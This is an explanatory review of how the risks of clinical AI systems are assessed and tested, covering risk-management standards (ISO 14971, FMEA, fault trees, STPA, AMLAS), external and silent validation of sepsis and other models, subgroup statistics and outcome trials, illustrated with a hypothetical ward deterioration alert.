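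Khlaaf also recommends that AI developers in every field adopt the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving that EASA also uses. It lists the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as road types, weather and speeds. In medicine, the intended use already names the patients and users, but an operational design domain could add the conditions of use. For the eye-screening system in Thailand, it could have included the room's lighting and internet speed, which caused many of the problems there. For the ward alert, it could include how often staff must record breathing rates.

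Permitted failure rates are harder to transfer. Airlines know how many hours their aircraft fly, whereas reports of injuries involving AI devices usually lack the number of uses. Vehicles also often have a safe fallback. An automated car can pull over, and an airline can keep an aircraft on the ground. A hospital can switch off its alert, but the patients are still ill, and some will deteriorate unnoticed. The risk of using a medical model therefore has to be compared with the risk of care without it.

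### Bank lending

US bank supervisors now define model risk in financial terms. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, defined it as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which narrows the definition to adverse financial consequences. If a bank wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, it loses some interest and the applicant may lose a home, but only the bank's loss clearly fits the new definition. US fair-lending law separately protects applicants from discrimination.

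The new guidance bases oversight on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business depends on it. The Federal Reserve notes that similar models can pose different risks at different banks, and that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. As of July 2026, supervisors had planned but not yet issued a request for information on those systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

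Hospitals could borrow two practices from banks. The first, which bank supervisors call effective challenge, is to have a model examined by experts who are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get it changed. The second is to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. If a hospital's deterioration and sepsis alerts both rely on breathing rates, a lapse in recording those rates could weaken both alerts at once.

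The financial definition of risk fits medicine poorly. A bank can set losses on some loans against profits on others because both belong to the bank. A hospital that adds up benefits and harms in the same way is combining outcomes for different patients, and a patient the alert misses does not benefit from the 400 others it catches.

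## How is risk assessed before a system is used?

Petersen and colleagues note that device regulations require manufacturers to manage risk. The maker of a ward alert must therefore decide which harms to patients are tolerable before any hospital uses the alert. Regulators in many countries recognise the procedure in ISO 14971, the standard that supplied the definitions of hazard, harm and risk. ISO published the current edition in 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025. The standard sets the order of the work but largely leaves the choice of techniques to the manufacturer.

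### From intended use to residual risk

The manufacturer starts with a plan that states how much risk is acceptable. ISO requires objective criteria but doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could follow the standard and reach different decisions about the same product. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical ward alert will accept at most five deaths or lasting injuries from missed alerts per 10,000 admissions.

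The maker then defines the intended use and any misuse that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. The alert is intended for adults on general wards where nurses measure vital signs every four hours. Nurses will predictably come to treat a patient without an alert as stable, and a hospital may try the software on children.

The next step is to identify the hazards and the hazardous situations, which are the circumstances that expose someone to a hazard. A missed alert creates a hazardous situation when a patient is deteriorating and nobody on the ward has noticed. If the alert misses 100 such patients and routine checks catch 60 of them, the other 40 are in a hazardous situation.

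To estimate the risk, the maker assigns a probability and a severity to the harm. If one in four of those 40 patients dies or suffers a lasting injury that a prompt response would have prevented, the estimate is ten such harms per 10,000 admissions. The maker then evaluates the risk by comparing this estimate with the plan. Ten exceeds the plan's limit of five, so the maker has to reduce the risk.

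A screen that shows nurses which measurements are overdue might cut the number of unnoticed patients from 40 to 20. The estimate would then fall to five, which just meets the criterion. ISO calls the risk that remains residual risk. The maker also has to check whether the screen creates new risks, for example by drawing nurses away from other patients. If a residual risk is still too high and no further safeguard is practicable, the maker can weigh it against the medical benefit. Finally, the maker judges all residual risks together, because their total can be too high even if each one is acceptable.

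The figures of 60 in 100 and one in four were guesses, so the maker has to correct them with information gathered while the system is in use. *State of the AI*, a 2026 account of a radiology group that builds its own algorithms, describes monitoring that checks both the probabilities in the hazard analysis and the effect of the safeguards. The group formed in 2019 but began this monitoring in earnest only in 2024.

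The standard does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. The manufacturer's estimate would probably be too low for a hospital whose nurses measure vital signs only every eight hours.

### What the machine learning guides add

Manufacturers usually identify risks from clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices. BSI and AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a joint guide from the British standards body and an American association for medical instrumentation, warns that manufacturers may lack such experience with machine learning, which makes them more likely to overlook hazards. The guide directs manufacturers to areas where machine learning adds risk, including data management, training, bias, health inequity and security. According to AAMI (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration had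 already recognised a 2022 predecessor of the guide.

ISO published its own guide, *Medical devices* (2026), in June. Like the earlier guide, it adds no steps to the process. The final draft advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the device's performance at the start of development, so that test results don't influence the criteria. These criteria are separate from the ones for risk. The ward alert could meet a performance target of 80% sensitivity and still cause more than five serious harms per 10,000 admissions.

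The draft also describes who should carry out the assessment. The team needs people who understand model development, computer networks, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow, and someone who knows what the data mean in practice. The 2023 guide and the ISO draft both include examples of hazards. BSI adds that the ISO guide covers drift and retraining. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

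### Scoring failures one by one

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to healthcare from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s. A team from several professions draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step can fail. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which the team uses to decide which failures to deal with first.

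For the ward alert, a team might produce these scores.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing breathing rate makes a failing patient's risk look low | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |
| A nurse dismisses a repeated alert that signals a new problem | 8 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| All scores freeze overnight while the screens look normal | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| A false alert delays another patient's painkillers by an hour | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

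The last two failures have the same product. If an occurrence score of 2 means about once in five years and a score of 6 means about once a week, then over five years the scores would freeze for one night, when several patients might die, and about 260 painkillers would be late. Most people would say that 260 hours of avoidable pain are not as bad as several deaths, but that is a value judgement, and a team that relies on the product treats the two as equal without discussing it.

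Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. An occurrence score of 6 means that a failure happens more often than one scored 2, but not how much more often. In this example it happens 260 times as often, but multiplication counts it as three times. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that 24 different combinations of scores give 120, and that changing a score by one point can have very different effects on the product. If one member of the ward's team persuades the others to score the late painkiller 5 for severity, its product rises to 150 and it overtakes the frozen scores. If they score the frozen scores 3 for occurrence, that product rises to 180.

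One remedy is to rank failures by severity first and use the other scores only to break ties. The car industry moved in this direction in 2019, when an American and a German trade association replaced the product of the scores in their joint handbook with a priority table that gives severity the most weight. On the ward, this would put the frozen scores at the top. But almost any failure of an alert for dying patients can end in death, so a team that scores each failure by its worst possible outcome will give most of them a 10 for severity, and the ranking will no longer separate them.

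Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, still use the product, but only for comparisons within one workflow. They scored 44 possible failures in proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment, first without any checks on individual treatment plans and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files lowered the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and a second dose calculation by 8.5%. They warn against reading these figures as reductions in clinical risk. A hospital could compare two versions of the ward alert in this way, but it could not conclude that every failure with a product below 100 is safe.

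### Working backwards from the harm

FMEA treats failures separately, although patients are often harmed by a combination of them. A fault tree shows these combinations. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. An "or" gate means that any one of the causes below it can produce the event above it, and an "and" gate means that all of them must occur.

On the ward, the top event is that a deteriorating patient gets no timely help. This happens only if the alert system fails to bring anyone to the bedside and routine checks also miss the patient. The alert system fails if the model misses the patient, which happens to 100 of the 500, or if nobody answers the alert promptly, which happens to 40 of the 400 flagged patients if nurses promptly answer 90% of alerts. If routine checks miss 40% of these 140 patients, 56 get no timely help.

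This calculation assumes that routine checks work equally well with and without an alert. If nurses relax when the alert is silent, the two safeguards are not independent. If they then overlook 60% of the 100 patients the alert missed, the total rises to 76. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review how classical safety methods could apply to advanced AI. They find that published attempts to quantify AI risks often neglect such dependencies.

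### Harm without a failure

Analysts use an FMEA or a fault tree mainly to look for failures. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, also covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people or software monitor a process and act on it to keep it within safe limits.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is the death or injury of a patient, and the hazard is that nobody assesses a deteriorating patient in time.

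It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom, and with what information. Managers set the alert threshold and decide how often nurses must measure vital signs. Nurses take the measurements and call the response team. The software receives the measurements and sends alerts to the nurses.

For every control action in the diagram, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe. The action may be missing when it is needed, or do harm when it is taken. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may stop too soon or go on too long. One unsafe control action for the ward alert is that the software sends no alert while a patient is deteriorating.

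The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. An FMEA would probably include a model error or a measurement that a nurse forgot. An STPA team also traces how information moves around the diagram. Suppose that, to save time, managers let nurses measure low-scoring patients every eight hours instead of every four. A patient has a low score at midnight and begins to deteriorate at one o'clock. The software uses the midnight values until eight in the morning, so the score stays low, and because it is low, nobody measures the patient sooner.

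In this scenario, the nurse followed the rule, the model calculated a reasonable probability from the values it had, and the network delivered those values. Because every part worked, a team that checks each step for failures could easily miss the scenario. With STPA, the team turns it into a requirement, for example that a low score must never lengthen the time between measurements.

A thorough FMEA team might still think of it. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same car collision avoidance system and got similar results. But this was a single case study, and its results may not carry over to a hospital ward, which depends much more on what people do.

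### Do teams find the hazards?

Shebl and colleagues compared the results of FMEA with real incidents. Two teams at English teaching hospitals analysed the use of the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then collected three years of incident reports from the same organisation. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they had not listed were omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem. A consultant who later read the results noticed further gaps, such as the absence of allergy checks.

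The scores did not match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Incident reports are a weak measure of frequency because staff do not report everything, and 22 incidents is a small sample. But under-reporting cannot explain why the teams overlooked omitted doses.

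Agreement between teams is also poor. An earlier paper on the same two teams found that only 17% of the failures they identified were common to both. Emert and colleagues cite a study in which experienced assessors' risk priority numbers varied tenfold. They add that assessors have trouble separating occurrence from detectability because it is often unclear when an error counts as detected in time.

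None of these studies included a team that worked without a formal method, so they cannot show whether FMEA finds more hazards than an ordinary discussion. They do show that a completed FMEA is weak evidence that a team has found everything important. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use other sources of information as well as their own experience. For the ward alert, these could include incident reports about delayed treatment from before the hospital introduced the alert.

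### Arguing that a system is safe enough

In industries such as rail and nuclear power, developers not only list hazards but also write a safety case, or assurance case, to explain why they consider the safeguards sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted this approach to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for the part of the argument it supports. For the ward alert, the stages could look like this.

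| Stage | What the developer has to justify | Ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | How the model contributes to hazards in the whole system | A missed alert matters less if nurses check patients every four hours |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets for the model | At least 80% sensitivity in every patient group |
| Data management | That the data suit these targets | Enough deteriorating patients from each group and from night shifts |
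| Model learning | The choice of model and training method | Reasons for preferring this model to a simpler one |
| Verification | That the model meets the targets on data its developers did not use | An independent test, including cases with missing breathing rates |
| Deployment | That the model still works inside the real system | Scores arrive on time, and a broken connection is visible |

Turning a safety goal into a target for the model is the difficult part. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to recognise pedestrians in their correct positions from 50 metres away. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The ward alert would fail its requirement in the table, because its sensitivity was only 40% in the small patient group described earlier. The developer would have to go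 back to the data or the training, and such repetition is an expected part of AMLAS.

AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, and mainly supervised models. Its argument rests on the explicit assumption that someone has already defined the safety requirements of the whole system correctly. If the hospital's hazard analysis never considered the eight-hour rule, the developer could complete all six stages and still leave that danger in place. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that safety cases in general do not replace the work of describing how harm could occur and estimating its likelihood, so developers should do that work first and use the results in the safety argument. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* contains advice for manufacturers on applying AMLAS in health settings.

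### AMLAS and a sepsis model

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. This model recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. The team included developers of the model and of AMLAS. Through reinforcement learning, the AI Clinician learned from records of past treatment which decisions lead to the highest reward. In the original version, the reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

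The team used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four dangerous situations. In one, a patient with very low blood pressure gets no vasopressors and little or no fluid. In another, a patient with high blood pressure gets the maximum dose of vasopressors. In the third, a patient who probably needs fluids gets none, and in the fourth, a patient who probably does not need fluids gets the maximum dose of them.

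The team then counted such decisions at 984,269 points in a database of intensive care records. Clinicians had made them at 21,489 of these points (2.2%), and the original model recommended them at 20,079. After the team retrained the model with a penalty for each dangerous decision, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure. The team estimated that the retrained model kept most of its expected benefit, but that estimate came from past records and the reward formula, so it does not show that more patients would survive.

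The assessment gave the developers a specific fault to correct and a way to measure the correction. The correction was modest, though, and the retrained model still recommended 88% as many dangerous decisions as clinicians had made, because the penalty discouraged these decisions but did not rule them out.

The definitions of unsafe decisions are also uncertain. When blood pressure was very low, clinicians gave little or no treatment 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A definition that labels more than half of clinicians' decisions in this situation unsafe probably includes some reasonable ones. The statistical comparison treats each decision as independent, even though many can come from the same patient, so the differences may be less certain than they appear. Festor and colleagues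 call the approach necessary but not sufficient.

### Can anyone know the probabilities in advance?

Khlaaf argues that AI developers often misapply methods from hardware engineering. FMEA and fault trees work well for parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers have measured how often this happens. Software failures, by contrast, are systematic and recur until someone changes the design. Machine learning is harder still to assess, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf considers the failure probabilities of such models an open problem and recommends assessing the whole system, using component methods such as FMEA for only part of the work.

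Systematic errors can still have a measurable frequency. If the ward alert catches 400 of 500 deteriorating patients in a test, its true sensitivity for patients like them is probably between about 76% and 83%. But unlike a pump's failure rate, the alert's error rate can change when another hospital in the same city starts using it.

Small numbers make the estimates much less certain. In the group where the alert caught 20 of 50 patients, the true sensitivity could be from about 28% to 54%. Rare failures may not appear in testing at all. If an error never occurs in 1,000 test admissions, its true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000.

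Khlaaf's objection applies less to an FMEA of a whole care process than to an FMEA of a model's components. In the proton therapy report, 33 of the 44 failures involved people, procedures, communication or how staff interact with machines. A team can usefully discuss such failures without knowing their exact rates, but the objection applies fully if the team presents its scores as measured probabilities.

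### Starting from the errors a model makes

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose a way to find hazards that nobody thought to list. They recommend that auditors first consider which errors a model could make in its clinical task, which parts of the system could contribute to them and what the consequences would be. The auditors then examine the errors the trained model actually makes.

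In exploratory error analysis, auditors read through the cases the model got wrong and look for anything they have in common. In subgroup testing, they measure performance separately for different groups of patients. In adversarial testing, they try to make the model fail. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for the audit, because each has information the other lacks. For example, the developer can inspect the training data, while the hospital's staff know that night nurses measure breathing rates less often.

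On the ward, auditors would read the records of the 100 missed patients and find that 30 belong to the small group, which accounts for only 50 of the 500 deteriorating patients. Auditors can find this problem even if no one predicted it, but only if the records show each patient's group. They also need a trained model and cases with known outcomes, so an audit comes too late to shape the first design.

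## How is a system tested before it affects decisions?

An audit of a model's errors can reveal only what its test cases contain. Developers usually start with their own data. For example, they might fit a ward alert to 80% of past admissions and test it on the other 20%, known as held-out data. This shows whether the model has learned something that applies to new patients or has only memorised the training cases. But the held-out patients come from the same hospitals and years as the rest, and the developers defined the outcome in the same way for all of them. If that definition is wrong, a model that reproduces the mistake will still score well.

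External validation tests a system on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The results can fall far below the developer's own, as they did for a sepsis alert from the American company Epic Systems.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic sells electronic health records, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems were its customers in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

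*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About one alert in eight was correct. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

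Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when. Testing on held-out data could not reveal this problem because its labels used the same definition.

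In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians. They scored it three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of the model's later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
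| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff suspected sepsis, when an alert would be most useful, the model ranked patients no better than chance. It also had less data at that point. But its inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its later success came from data that reflected what doctors had already concluded.

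Epic disputed the 2021 findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, because the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. The company said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team but not ward nurses and doctors. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

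The threshold cannot explain the poor result, because the AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. Michigan's own operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The model missed two-thirds of the cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The point about the 183 patients whose treatment was late is stronger, since finding them could have saved lives. But to find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each one found.

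The Michigan results also came from only one place. Later research, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One external validation can show that a model fails somewhere, but a good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee that the model will work well at another.

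### The revised model and local validation

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. It released this version in 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees, uses the international consensus definition of sepsis known as Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital retrain it on data from its own past patients. A hospital can then do local validation, which means testing the model on patients from the place where it will be used.

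Wong also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

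The four systems needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. Michigan had to raise alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Michigan's 60% excludes the 30% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

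Two more studies tested the new version without showing its scores to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained model at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General's health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general model, without local training, at three hospitals in the Boston area.

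| Study | Encounters | AUROC per stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The apparently consistent figures depend on choices that a buyer could easily overlook. When Dutta and colleagues applied two other official definitions of sepsis to the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.85 with one and 0.94 with the other. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and sepsis was very rare among them. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

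As with eCARTv5, the results depend on what is counted. When Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in each stay, the model had six false alerts for every true one. The ratio rose to 24 to one when they counted hour by hour, as staff would experience the alerts, and the AUROC was 0.62. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later correct one. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should therefore test the model with the silencing rule switched on.

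### Silent trials

Even a hospital's own past records differ from what a model receives live. A nurse who measures a breathing rate at two o'clock may not enter it until half past three, but the stored record shows it at two. A test on stored records then gives the model the value 90 minutes earlier than the model would have received it in live use.

A silent trial runs the system on live data without showing its output to the people who decide. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside health records, includes silent trials of 12 models. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One possible reason *DEPLOYR* gives is that some data in the hospital's archive were not available live.

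The drop can be much larger. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some infants recover without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors tell them apart with repeated scans and sometimes with invasive tests that involve a catheter and radiation. The model was meant to distinguish the two groups from early ultrasound images.

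On a random 20% of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. The team then ran it silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.50, the sensitivity 100% and the specificity 0%, because the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. If doctors had relied on it, healthy infants could have undergone painful tests or even surgery.

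The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After retraining with the new data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

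A doctor would see no difference between the two kinds of file, and a hazard analysis could easily have missed the fault. The silent trial exposed it at no risk to the infants. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a hospital trust in England used the same approach for software that finds signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, and that the results went into the safety case.

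A longer silent trial can also reveal drift. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month trial of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUROC was 0.61 in the trial, down from 0.65 in validation, partly because the types of appointment had changed. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output.

### Testing small groups

Each of these stages can include subgroup testing, which is limited mainly by the number of cases. Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the condition, so a subgroup with thousands of members may still have very few cases.

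If an alert catches a share *p* of *n* cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Ten times as many cases therefore make the margin only about three times smaller. Suppose the ward alert catches 80% of the deteriorating patients in a group. With a method that is more accurate for small numbers, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Cases caught | Observed sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
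|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

With 20 cases of deterioration, the hospital cannot tell an alert that misses one patient in ten from one that misses four in ten. If the ward admits 1,000 patients a month and 50 of them deteriorate, collecting 200 cases takes four months. Collecting 200 cases from a group that accounts for a tenth of the ward's cases takes more than three years.

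Published intervals can hide this uncertainty. Kwong and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but the test included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. Researchers often calculate intervals by repeatedly resampling their own data. If the model caught all six cases, every resample also gives 100%. The method used for the ward alert gives an interval of 61% to 100% for six out of six. In an extreme example, Dutta and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.04 for patients admitted from obstetrics, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05, based on a single case of sepsis.

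The choice of measure matters as much as the sample size. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, so the model seemed to work better for younger patients. But at the common threshold it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, against 67% in the older one. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the older group's figure. The model ranked young patients well but gave nearly all of them low scores. Wong and colleagues found no group for which the model worked disproportionately badly, but they compared AUROCs, which cannot reveal this kind of problem.

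A hospital that tests a model on many patient groups will also find some poor results by chance. If it examines 20 groups, about one of the 95% confidence intervals will miss its group's true value. A bad result in one small group is a reason to collect more cases from that group before deciding whether the model fails there.

### Do patients do better?

An accurate alert may not change patients' outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of the patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others, so the alert clearly identified patients at higher risk. But flagged patients were just as likely to die or go to intensive care when the system notified a nurse as when it did not. In another trial, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, alerts for 571 patients went either to a rapid response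 team or to nobody. The rate of transfer to intensive care was 17.8% when the team received the alerts and 18.2% when it did not.

A more recent trial, of the CONCERN system, had a better result. CONCERN predicts deterioration from how nurses keep records, because a worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes. It shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to show the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

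There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

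The analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there did not count as a death. There were more such transfers with the icon, so this rule could explain part of the difference in deaths. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and, before the trial began, changed its design from a comparison over time to a randomised one. CONCERN is still much stronger evidence than any AUROC, but other hospitals should not expect deaths to fall by a third.

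In imaging, the largest trial is MASAI, which tested AI in breast screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to the usual reading of each image by two radiologists. The main outcome was interval cancer, which appears between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. AI-supported screening also found more cancers without more false positives, according to ecancer. These figures do not show whether fewer women die of breast cancer as a result.

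### How much evidence is enough?

Some researchers want trials like these before hospitals use a model widely. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that a medical model is an intervention like any other, so developers should judge it by what happens to patients. Observational comparisons are easier to run but can mislead. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), among patients the model flagged, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within a day of an alert had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But staff decided whom to reassess, and they may have responded more on well-staffed shifts, when patients would have done better anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

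*Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026), a review of the simpler early warning scores used on many wards, found the same weakness. The apparent reduction in deaths came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the scores, without a control group. The one cluster-randomised trial showed no improvement.

Others object that trials are too slow and too narrow to be a general requirement. Rossetti and colleagues trained CONCERN on admissions from 2015 to 2019 and finished the trial in October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of one company's software (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and its result may not hold for later versions or other products.

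Trials also have to be very large when the harm is rare. Suppose the maker of the ward alert wants to prove that its screen of overdue measurements halves deaths and lasting injuries from missed alerts, from ten to five per 10,000 admissions. A trial would need about 47,000 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised whole wards. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone. A small trial is not necessarily better than none. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI tools, of which 59% took place at a single centre and only about a fifth had a low risk of bias.

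Badal, Lee and Esserman (2023), in *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, add that no model is likely to work well everywhere. They would rather developers built tools that hospitals can easily retrain for their own patients and evaluate regularly. On this view, local validation and monitoring can serve the same purpose as a trial, and they test the version a hospital uses on its own patients.

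Hospitals often skip this testing. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) found that reviews widely recommend monitoring but don't specify which measures to use, how often to check them or what result should trigger action. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 7 of 36 eye-imaging products on the market. Only 27% of the studies of the other products stated which version they had tested.

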